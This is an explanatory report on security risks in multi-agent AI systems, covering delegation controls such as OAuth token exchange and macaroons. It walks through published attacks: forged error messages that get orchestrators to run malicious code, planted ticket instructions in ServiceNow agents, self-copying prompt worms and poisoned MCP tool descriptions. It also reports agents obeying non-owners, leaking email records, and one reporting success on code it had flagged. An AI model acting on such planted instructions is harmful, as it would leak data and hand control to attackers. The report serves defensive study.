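Agents mostly communicate in ordinary language, which makes delegation riskier. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), a study of how readily models comply with instructions, notes that agents often instruct each other through the same user role a person would use. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them.

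Agents also pass results back up the chain. These include content, such as the text of a web page, and status information, such as a message that a file wouldn't open. The orchestrator uses the status information to decide which agent to call next, so an attacker who can forge it can influence what the whole system does.

### From a malicious page to a trusted report

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this kind of forgery. In its simplest form, the attack works like this:

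1. A user asks the system to open a file that, unknown to the user, an attacker wrote.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent.
3. The agent returns the contents, which the attacker has made to look like an error message. The message claims that the system can open the file only by running it as a program.
4. The orchestrator is designed to work around errors. It treats the message as the sub-agent's own account of the problem and asks a code-running agent to run the file.
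5. The program runs and gives the attacker control of the computer.

The file-reading agent did its job correctly and had no permission to run anything. But it became a confused deputy because its report presented a stranger's text as information from a trusted part of the system. The researchers call this "laundering" the attacker's request.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, close to their default settings. They used two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models, but only the GPT-4o models worked with CrewAI. They varied the fake error and the wording of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. When the attack began on a web page, the systems ran the malicious code in 45 to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Averaging the per-model rates in the same table gives 49 to 77%, so the published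 range is approximate. Three older injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of trials in the setups where the researchers tried them.

The fake error is planted text that an agent acts on, so that comparison doesn't mean multi-agent systems are immune to ordinary injection. It worked better than the older templates because the attackers designed it for the way these systems coordinate, while the templates were made for single agents. The models date from 2024, and newer ones resist planted text much better, so the rates would probably be lower for current systems.

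The more worrying failures came after an agent had noticed the danger. One agent's refusal protects the system only if the other agents learn about it and have to respect it. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, yet systems built on it ran the code in more than half of the web-page trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote one with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

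### Requests from agents and requests from people

A model might also be more likely to carry out a harmful request when it comes from another agent than when it comes from a person. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could be made to install malicious software by three routes. In the direct test, the user's message contained the instruction. In the document test, the researchers hid it in a file that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the peer test, one agent retrieved a file like this and passed the instruction to a second agent with command-line access to carry out.

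| Route | Models that ran the software at least once |
|---|---|
| User's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These are shares of models, not attack success rates. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked, so a model that resisted 17 times out of 18 would still count as vulnerable. Only a few models account for the difference between the routes. Llama 4 resisted both the user's message and the document but ran the software when a peer agent asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document.

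Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other AI agents and apply weaker safety rules to them. That may be right, but the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions and return the output, and it received the command without the surrounding document that might have looked suspicious. A model with the same job might have complied just as readily if a person had sent the command. A company that builds its refund agent this way is at risk under either explanation.

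In trust games, where a player decides how much to entrust to a partner, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) found that models trusted humans more than agents. Rank may matter more than whether the partner is a human or an agent. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent send another a request that models should refuse, and varied which agent had higher status. Lower-status agents were more likely to comply. If that carries over to working systems, a sub-agent is a weak check on an orchestrator that an attacker has fooled.

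Agents may also obey people they have no reason to obey. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, refusing only those that looked overtly suspicious. They disclosed 124 email records to one of these people. An instruction to pay a refund looks like normal work to a refund agent, regardless of who originated it.

### Borrowing a stronger agent's authority

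In the procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a hypothetical company uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

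An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses. Nobody considered the tool dangerous, because it couldn't make payments or change contracts. But the procurement agent can do both, so the attacker uses the tool to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user couldn't, without triggering an alert. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays the investigation.

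The company made several decisions that let a small compromise become a large one. If the agent had only been able to draft approvals, the attacker would have obtained only a bad draft. If the agents further along the chain had compared each payment with the original order, they would have stopped some of the false ones. If the logs had recorded whose request led to each action, investigators could have traced the payments to the tool. The scenario illustrates how a compromise can spread and isn't evidence of how often this happens.

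Researchers have demonstrated something similar in a commercial product. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how a user with few permissions could exploit this:

1. Costello created an account that could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. He used it to open a ticket with planted instructions in the description.
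2. An administrator asked an agent that categorizes tickets to process the new one. Unless a company changes the setting, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever starts the task, so this agent had the administrator's.
3. The planted instructions called for the agent to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's, and to find another agent if it couldn't do this itself. The categorizing agent's job was to read and summarize tickets, so the software recruited a second agent that could update records.
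4. The second agent copied the text. Costello's low-privilege account owned the ticket, so it could now read the confidential information.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email data out of the system.

The attack depended on configuration. Both models that customers could choose supported agent discovery, and by default the software made published agents discoverable and grouped those in the same channel into one team. ServiceNow told Costello that this behavior was intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025), which reported the finding in November, quotes Costello as saying that it "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it benefits from concern about them, but ServiceNow confirmed the behavior. Costello tested agents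 he had set up himself, so his results show what the defaults allowed but not how many customers were at risk.

A company that reviewed the categorizing agent alone would have rated it fairly safe. But through the other agents on its team, the agent could do anything they could do with the administrator's permissions. The support company has the same problem if Version B's reader can delegate tasks to the refund agent.

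Human approval doesn't necessarily remove the risk of delegation, because the reviewer may not see what the other agents will do. A reviewer who approves "resolve this complaint", for example, may not know that it includes a refund. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe approval screens that show the first agent's general plan but hide that a second agent will make a payment and a third will change a financial database. They used AI to generate their list of threats and had one expert do the first review, so their paper is weak evidence about how common such screens are.

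### Prompts that copy themselves

A planted instruction can also direct an agent to copy it into its own messages, so that the next agent reads it and does the same. Morris II was an early demonstration, from 2024. The prompt spread through a simulated company email system in which each mailbox had an AI assistant, and it extracted confidential data, according to a summary by Triedman and colleagues. Its success depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old emails. Another 2024 experiment, Prompt Infection, spread instructions between the agents of a single system and led them to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time with GPT-4o.

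A compromised agent sends the attacker's message to other agents as part of its normal work, so the attacker doesn't need access to the channel between them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports an experiment in which one doctored image, given to one agent, eventually compromised more than a million others.

Later work studied software in real use. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between different production agent frameworks without any human action. The attack stores itself in files that agents reload automatically, so it combines delegation with persistent memory, and restarting an agent wouldn't remove it. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested self-spreading attacks with five models but predicts that they would spread more slowly outside the laboratory, because real channels carry many other messages that compete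 for the model's attention, some operators restrict which files an agent may write or which commands it may run, and platforms may cut off or filter long messages.

Slowing the spread can make a large difference because an outbreak tends to grow only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Suppose each compromised agent sends the prompt to 12 others, and each copy succeeds 10% of the time. Each agent then compromises 1.2 more on average, and the outbreak tends to grow. If the success rate falls to 5%, each compromises only 0.6 more, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first. A company can also get below the threshold of one by limiting how many agents each agent may contact, even if the model is no better at resisting the prompt.

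### How plain mistakes build up

Delegation can cause failures even without an attacker. The reader agent might misread an order number, and every later agent would then do its own job correctly on the wrong order. If a task has *n* independent steps that each succeed with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, that is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for 20.

Like repeated attacks, the steps of a real task aren't independent. Ten steps that each fail 5% of the time would all succeed on 95% of tasks if the failures fell on the same difficult 5%, but on only 50% if no two failures fell on the same task. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. If a check at each step caught and repaired four errors in five, the failure rate per step would fall from 5% to 1%, and the ten-step task would succeed about 90% of the time.

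Each extra agent in a chain adds another chance of a mistake that could spoil the task. An extra agent also makes an attack harder if the attacker has to fool every agent in turn and each one makes its own judgment. If the later agents accept whatever the first one reports, the attacker only has to fool the first.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues measured how the arrangement of agents affects performance. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. They ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with tasks that included financial analysis, web browsing, software repair and planning in Minecraft. In the "independent" arrangement, several agents work separately and the software joins their answers without comparing them. In the "hybrid" arrangement, sub-agents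 work under an orchestrator but also have some contact with each other.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 from the text that agents generated as they worked, as a measure of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. It doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. The researchers' measure of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The completion rates in the table imply that independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and a single agent 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, while peers failed slightly less often than a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for factors such as efficiency,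 the amplification measured from the agents' text didn't significantly predict performance on its own.

The effect of splitting up the work depended much more on the task. An orchestrator improved results by 80.8% in financial analysis, where agents could research news, company filings and operations separately. It lowered them by 50.3% in the Minecraft task, where each step depended on the one before and the agents used much of their budget on messages. A simple refund is more like the Minecraft task, because the agent has to find the order, then check the policy, then pay.

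The benefit of an orchestrator also depends on whether it checks what it receives. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as something that spreads over a network of agents. The error grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where β is the rate at which it passes along each connection, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) is a measure of how connected the network is. If every agent communicates with the same number of others, ρ(A) equals that number. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, an error would grow among agents that each talk to four others and fade if each talked to two.

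In that study's experiments, errors spread quickly through central hubs and built up more slowly in decentralized groups. Kim and colleagues instead found that errors were amplified least under an orchestrator, probably because it cross-checked the sub-agents' work before combining it. An orchestrator that only passes messages on can spread an error directly to every sub-agent, a risk GovTech warns about in designs with one controlling agent.

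### When splitting up the work reduces risk

The alternative to several agents is often one agent with all their permissions. If Version B had no sub-agents, the same model would read strangers' tickets and issue refunds, and a single successful injection would be enough to steal money. Delegation lets the company assign those two tasks to separate agents.

In an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, delegating to a second agent blocked an attack only when that agent's tool was narrow. The researchers replaced the command line with a narrow tool for testing network connections and repeated their attacks on three models. A single agent could still be tricked into passing a hidden command to the tool. With two agents, the attack failed on all three models because the second agent took only the network address from the request and ignored the rest. When the researchers gave the second agent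 a more flexible tool that could start other programs, the attack succeeded on all three again.

The messages the agents are allowed to send each other matter just as much. Suppose an injection fools the reader in 1% of attempts. If the reader sends the refund agent a free-text summary and the refund agent accepts it, the attacker succeeds about 1% of the time. If the refund agent judged the request for itself and failed independently 1% of the time, both would fail together in one attempt in 10,000. Two copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, since a text that fools one will often fool the other. It is safer to limit the reader, like the second model in CaMeL, to returning an order number and a complaint category, and to have ordinary software reject anything else.

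Having agents check each other's work modestly reduces honest mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it cut factual errors by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easier to verify. If checking cut the error rate of every step in the ten-step task by 22.7%, the chance of completing the task would rise only from 60% to about 67%. Checking would also take far more computing, since the orchestrator arrangement used nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

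A checker works best when it has evidence that the first agent couldn't alter. A second agent that rereads the same ticket will see the same false claim and perhaps the same planted instructions. If it looks up the order in the company's database instead, it can see that the customer never paid. The company doesn't need a language model for a comparison that simple.

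## Controls on delegation chains

When Version B's refund agent asks the payment service to refund order 5512, the service can check the request properly only if it has a record of who originally asked, which agents passed the request on, and what each of them had permission to do. The two easiest ways to connect agents lose some of this information.

### Shared accounts and forwarded logins

A company can give all its agents one *service account*, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. The payment service then receives the same account name whether the request began with a manager, a clerk or a planted sentence in a ticket. The account also needs every permission that any agent needs, so even the reader agent could issue refunds.

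Alternatively, the company can forward the login of the clerk who started the task. The payment service then applies the clerk's limits, but it can't detect that an agent was involved, and every agent in the chain can do whatever the clerk can. Costello's attack on ServiceNow's agents depended on them running with all the permissions of the administrator who started the task. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls forwarding a user's login *impersonation* and distinguishes it from *delegation*, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the request shows that the agent is acting for someone else.

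Most online services control access with *access tokens*, credentials that a program presents to a service. A token's *scope* is the list of actions it permits. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for issuing tokens, lets someone allow a calendar app to read their airline bookings without giving it their airline password. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, argues that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and one program connects directly to one service. A delegation chain can break both assumptions. According to the survey, companies that use OAuth unchanged end up either reusing the user's token or giving agents broad, permanent keys.

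### An identity for each agent

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose that each agent have exactly one unique identifier and prove it with a short-lived credential. The agent signs with a private cryptographic key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. Kasselman and colleagues call permanent API keys an "antipattern" because anyone who copies one can use it, and because the keys don't identify the user and are hard for companies to replace.

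ASD's ACSC and its partners add that a company should keep a registry of its agents, refuse any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. This would catch an agent that somebody set up for a test and forgot about.

Kasselman and colleagues also insist that the language model never have access to the credentials. The software around the model attaches them when making a call, so a planted instruction can't get the model to reveal them. But a misled model can still request a harmful call, and the software will attach a valid credential to it.

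Before issuing credentials to an agent, a system can check the agent's code and the computer it runs on. This might expose a refund agent that an attacker has replaced or altered. It won't detect a prompt injection, which changes neither the code nor the computer.

Some agents may need no credentials. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a "logged out" mode that some developers offer, in which an agent acts without access to the user's accounts. This mode would suit an agent that only reads public web pages.

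### Exchanging tokens along the chain

Token exchange, the OAuth extension that Jones and colleagues define in the standard RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step. In Version B, it could work like this:

1. A clerk logs in and asks the orchestrator to clear the day's refunds. The company's *authorization server*, the program that issues tokens, gives the orchestrator a token that names the clerk as the user and the orchestrator as the *actor*, the party acting for her. Only the refund agent accepts this token.
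2. The orchestrator sends the token to the refund agent with an order number.
3. The refund agent sends the token to the authorization server, together with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token for the payment service.
4. The server checks both, applies the company's rules and issues the new token. The token in the standard's own example lasts 60 seconds.
5. The refund agent presents the new token to the payment service, which decides whether to pay.

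The new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "refund",
  "exp": 1791331260,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the person whose authority the agents are using. The "aud" field identifies the only service that should accept the token, and "exp" is the token's expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer "act" identifies the refund agent as the current actor, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the orchestrator as an earlier actor. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

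The standard requires the payment service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service can't refuse a refund on the grounds that the request passed through the orchestrator. If the company wants to keep a certain agent out of refund chains, the authorization server has to refuse to issue the token.

The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token will record the delegation chain. If the refund agent sends the clerk's token without proof of its own identity, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even if the agent sends both, the server can issue a token that doesn't record both parties. The new token can be narrower than the old one, but the standard doesn't require this. A company could therefore adopt token exchange and still have the problems of a forwarded login.

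The clerk's token can include a "may_act" field naming the agent allowed to act for her, so the server can refuse a token exchange requested by any other agent. The server can also require every program to prove its identity before an exchange. Without that check, anyone who stole a token could exchange it for others.

### Permissions that can only shrink

With token exchange, the authorization server has to narrow the permissions at each step. A *macaroon*, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets the agents do this themselves. It contains a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a code that protects the list. To produce the code, software uses a keyed hash function H, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short code that nobody can feasibly work backwards from:

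s₀ = H(K, token number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "refunds only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "at most $200")

K is a secret key that only the payment service holds. The payment service creates the token and gives the orchestrator s₁ with the first caveat. The orchestrator adds the second caveat, computes s₂ from s₁, and passes only s₂ and the list of caveats to the refund agent. The refund agent can add further caveats in the same way, but to remove the $200 limit it would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. The payment service recomputes the codes from K and checks that the last one matches the one it received. It also requires the refund to satisfy every caveat, so adding "at most $1,000" later wouldn't raise the limit.

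An agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting a central server, which makes long chains faster, but nothing forces the agent to narrow it. A misled orchestrator could pass on s₁ without the $200 caveat, and the refund agent would get a token with no limit on the amount. The codes also don't show who added each caveat, so a company that wants to trace responsibility has to record that separately. Some later designs, such as Biscuit, use public-key signatures, which let any service verify a token without holding the secret that created it.

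*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require the system at each step to ensure that delegated permissions never exceed those of the party delegating them, and to validate the whole chain. This goes further than token exchange, where earlier actors in the chain don't affect access decisions.

### Which refund fails

Suppose the company sets these permissions for the clerk and the two agents:

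| | Read orders | Issue refunds | Change a customer's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Yes | Up to $500 | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Yes | Up to $200 | No |
| Refund agent | Yes | Up to $1,000 | No |
| **Permitted to all three** | **Yes** | **Up to $200** | **No** |

The bottom row is the *intersection* of the three sets, which is all the chain should be able to do. The orchestrator has the lowest refund limit because it handles information from strangers' tickets, and the company wants a person to deal with large refunds. The refund agent has a high limit because managers also use it.

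The table shows what would happen to three refund requests under each way of connecting the agents, assuming the shared service account has the refund agent's limit.

| Refund | Shared service account | Clerk's forwarded login | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| $350 | Paid | Paid | Refused |
| $800 | Paid | Refused | Refused |

The $350 refund is within both the clerk's limit and the refund agent's, so checking either limit alone would allow it. Enforcing the intersection of the limits blocks it. If the refund agent requests a token that covers $350, the authorization server rejects the request because the orchestrator's limit is $200. If the agent gets a $200 token and then requests a $350 refund anyway, the payment service rejects it. If the refund is legitimate, the clerk has to issue it herself.

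The intersection rule would also have blocked Costello's attack if ServiceNow's categorizing agent had been allowed only to read tickets. The second agent would have inherited that limit and couldn't have copied anything into his ticket. But companies often delegate because the first agent can't do the job itself. In those cases, they can separate permission to request an action from permission to carry it out. The orchestrator's $200 limit would then apply to the refunds it can request, while the payment service would accept payment instructions only from the refund agent.

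A further problem with unattended agents is that often no clerk has started the task. Version B could treat the customer who opened the ticket as the user, which would limit the chain to that customer's records. But the customer has no right to approve refunds, so the company has to set the refund limit itself.

### Misuse within the permissions

Controls on delegation limit what a misled agent can do and help show which agent acted, but they do not stop the agent from misusing the permissions it has. For example, if a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, an $80 refund would pass every check, because the clerk, the orchestrator and the refund agent all have permission to issue it and every token is genuine.

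The remaining damage depends on how narrow those permissions are. If a token allows any number of refunds up to $200 and lasts five minutes, an agent that issues one a second could pay out $60,000 before it expires. A token for a single refund on order 5512 limits the loss to $200. The authorization server would have to issue many more tokens, but it can do that quickly.

The company also has to write down what each agent may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of limit in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. *Task scoping* specifies what an agent may do, such as drafting a financial report. *Resource scoping* specifies which data and tools it may use. They recommend relying mainly on resource scoping, because ordinary software can enforce it even when someone has tricked the model. It is much harder for software to check whether an agent is keeping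 to a task such as "resolving a complaint".

Formal rules are tedious to write and can become long and specific to one system. South and colleagues suggest that a person describe the limits in plain language and a language model translate them into formal rules, which the person then reviews. A manager might write that the refund agent can see orders but not payroll files. The manager would still need to understand the formal version well enough to notice an error. South and colleagues leave it to future work to test how reliably models do this translation.

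### Chain length, revocation and checks at every call

OIDC-A would let companies cap the length of a chain. A refund in Version B passes through two agents, so a cap of two would prevent the refund agent from bringing in a third. It would also stop agents from handing a vague task back and forth indefinitely, as long as the system counts every handoff. But a cap is a crude control, because Costello's attack needed only two agents and an orchestrator could direct a hundred sub-agents without making the chain any longer. ASD's ACSC and its partners instead advise companies to forbid unapproved delegation unless it has an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted permission to whom.

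*Revocation* means canceling a token before it expires. Under the token exchange standard, canceling a token does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained from it. Suppose the company discovers at 10:00 that the orchestrator is following planted instructions and cancels its token. If the refund agent obtained a 60-second token just before 10:00, it can keep paying refunds for up to a minute. With an eight-hour token, it could continue until almost 18:00. The company can build a system that also cancels the tokens obtained from the orchestrator's, but it would have to track each one and notify every service that accepts them.

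Kasselman and colleagues treat short token lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. This works only if the agent can't keep renewing its access. A *refresh token* lets a program obtain new access tokens without the user. Jones and colleagues expect that servers typically won't issue one in a token exchange, but they allow it for programs that need access when the user is absent. Unattended agents fit that description, so the least supervised deployments are also the most likely to keep access after the original permission ends.

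Short lifetimes also don't help if the company changes a permission while a token is still valid. If a manager lowers the orchestrator's limit to $100, a token issued a moment earlier still allows $200. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking identity and permission with a central policy service on every request, and requiring a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. These checks would have helped in their hypothetical support-ticket scenario, where the agent checked its permissions only at start-up.

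Every agent then depends on the central service. If it fails, the company must either stop issuing refunds or issue them unchecked. The agencies advise setting systems to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which is sensible for refunds but would leave customers waiting during an outage.

Companies often route requests through intermediary software, such as a load balancer, that ends one encrypted connection and opens another. An identity established by the first connection may not carry over to the second. Signing the request itself solves this, but an attacker who copies a signed request may be able to resend it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest giving each request a short expiry time and a unique number, so that the payment service can reject a second copy of the same refund request.

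### Signed records

A useful record of a refund would include the clerk, both agents, the permissions in the token, the amount and the result. If the payment service signs each record, investigators can detect later changes. If each record also contains a hash of the previous one, they can detect a deletion from the middle of the log. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping one unified log of all exchanges between agents, denying agents write access to it, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. In their hypothetical example, a software-update agent could delete the firewall logs because no such controls were in place.

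In the framework that South and colleagues propose, the user signs a *delegation token* that refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent. The delegation token can include an address where services report what the agent did, so the user could see its activity at many companies in one place.

A chain of tokens records whose authority the agents used, but not what input led them to use it. If a customer writes a false ticket that leads to a refund, every signature will be valid and the customer won't appear in the log, so investigators might blame the clerk instead. The company should therefore record which tickets, web pages and memory entries were in each agent's context window when it made its request.

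### Standards and adoption in 2026

Companies can already issue and exchange short-lived tokens, but they have no standard format for describing a whole delegation chain. According to *AI Identity*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) project on software and AI identity lists this as an obstacle to adoption by businesses.

Several groups have submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards:

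- The proposal from Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, combines existing standards instead of inventing a new one. An IETF working group has adopted it, and Kasselman and colleagues' July draft has given way to a working-group version.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to preserve and check the path through successive exchanges. They differ in how much of the path they disclose, which matters when a chain crosses between companies that don't want to reveal their internal systems.
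- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format for the "act" field, because different types of token currently have no consistent one.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions so that a chain can also include evidence that the user consented.

The last three are individual submissions. None of the four is a finished standard, and an IETF draft expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A company that implements one now may have to redo that work later.

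The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief, which draws on discussions with security experts at its member companies and elsewhere, lists identity management as an open research question. It says existing login standards assume predictable software and a single identity behind each request. It also suggests granting permissions only for a specific task and removing them immediately afterward, but acknowledges that this would be inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar daily from an inbox. The brief describes auditable records of an agent's inputs, reasons and approvals as "a possible future state", which suggests that even the large developers don't yet consider them standard practice.

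There is little evidence that agent deployments have adopted token exchange. Microsoft, Salesforce and other companies were already using it in production when it became a standard in 2020, but to connect ordinary services. The case for extending it to agents is based on how tokens work rather than on measured reductions in losses. Researchers could test it by running the same prompt injections against two versions of a refund system, one with a shared account and one with tokens whose permissions narrow at each delegation, and comparing how much money each pays out.

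## Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol

Version B's agents connect to tools that other people write and run through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Narrow tokens limit what the agents can do in the company's own payment service, but not what these tools return.

### How a tool call travels

The AI application, here the software that runs the support agent's loop, is called the *host*. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to the host. The host creates a separate *client* for each server to carry messages between them. Some servers run on the same computer as the host and can open any file the host's user can open. Others run on someone else's computers and communicate over the web.

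Suppose the company connects a server that belongs to its parcel courier. Under the current specification, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tracking a parcel would work like this:

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it needs. One entry might be "track_parcel", which returns a parcel's latest location and needs a parcel number.
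2. The host puts the descriptions into the context window, next to those from every other connected server.
3. A customer asks where an order is. The model reads the descriptions, picks "track_parcel" and produces a request with the parcel number.
4. The client sends the request to the courier's server, which runs its own code and returns a result. The result can contain text, images, audio or structured data.
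5. The host adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes a reply or calls another tool.

The courier's text therefore reaches the model twice, first as a tool description before any customer has asked anything, and again as a tool result. The specification recommends but doesn't require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and Version B has no one to refuse a call.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The courier, for example, would receive a parcel number without the complaint that came with it. But the host combines text from all the servers, and the protocol lets each application decide how to manage that combined context. These restrictions therefore limit what a server can read much more than they limit what its text can lead the model to do.

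### Scale in 2026

Developers usually build MCP software with free software development kits (SDKs) for their programming language. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own blog, reports close to 500 million monthly downloads of the main SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year, and reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems download the same SDK repeatedly.

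The official public registry, where anyone can list a server, has grown even faster. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in the 89 days from the end of April. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 in August. Many of these are probably hobby projects. The median server whose code Kraishan examined had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled the registry and excluded servers most often because they never started.

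### Malicious descriptions and results

*Tool poisoning* means placing malicious instructions in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated it on Cursor, a coding application, using a server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer, including login keys, and pass their contents to the tool in an extra input field. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the server.

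Cursor prompted the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window showed a simplified version that hid the stolen key. Because the text shown to the user differed from the text the model was working with, the approval gave little protection.

For the support agent, the equivalent would be a translation tool whose description contains an instruction to include the customer's full record "for context". An agent that followed the instruction would send the record out through an ordinary tool call.

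In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks work. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and used language models to help write 1,348 malicious test cases (although their breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497). For each case, they added a poisoned tool to the agent's prompt, next to the real server's tools, and gave the agent a harmless request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used one of the legitimate tools to do the damage, and the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

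Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The rate depended on what the description tried to achieve:

| Aim of the poisoned description | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a detail in a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
| Imitate a common function, such as a clock, and demand a harmful call before using it | 36.7% |
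| Pose as a background check and demand a harmful call before related tasks | 26.7% |

Attacks that change a detail probably work best because the agent still does what the user asked, with one value altered. This is a risk for an agent that sends refunds and replies, although the attack fails if ordinary software, not the agent, fills in the recipient.

Models rarely recognized the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in under 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the agent ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of failed attacks, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures, although calling that tool could also do harm.

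The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is mixed. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for the smallest Qwen3 model from 14.0% to 41.8%, and the other Qwen3 models also became more vulnerable. But with reasoning on, attacks succeeded less often against the 14-billion-parameter model than against the 8-billion one, and less often against the largest model than against the 32-billion one.

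All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and recent models resist planted instructions much better, so the rates would probably be lower today. But that improvement may not fully carry over to instructions planted in tool descriptions. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts from an older test out of tool results and into tool descriptions, almost none worked. Attacks in descriptions need different wording, such as a rule about when to act, so a model that resists one kind of attack hasn't necessarily been tested on the other.

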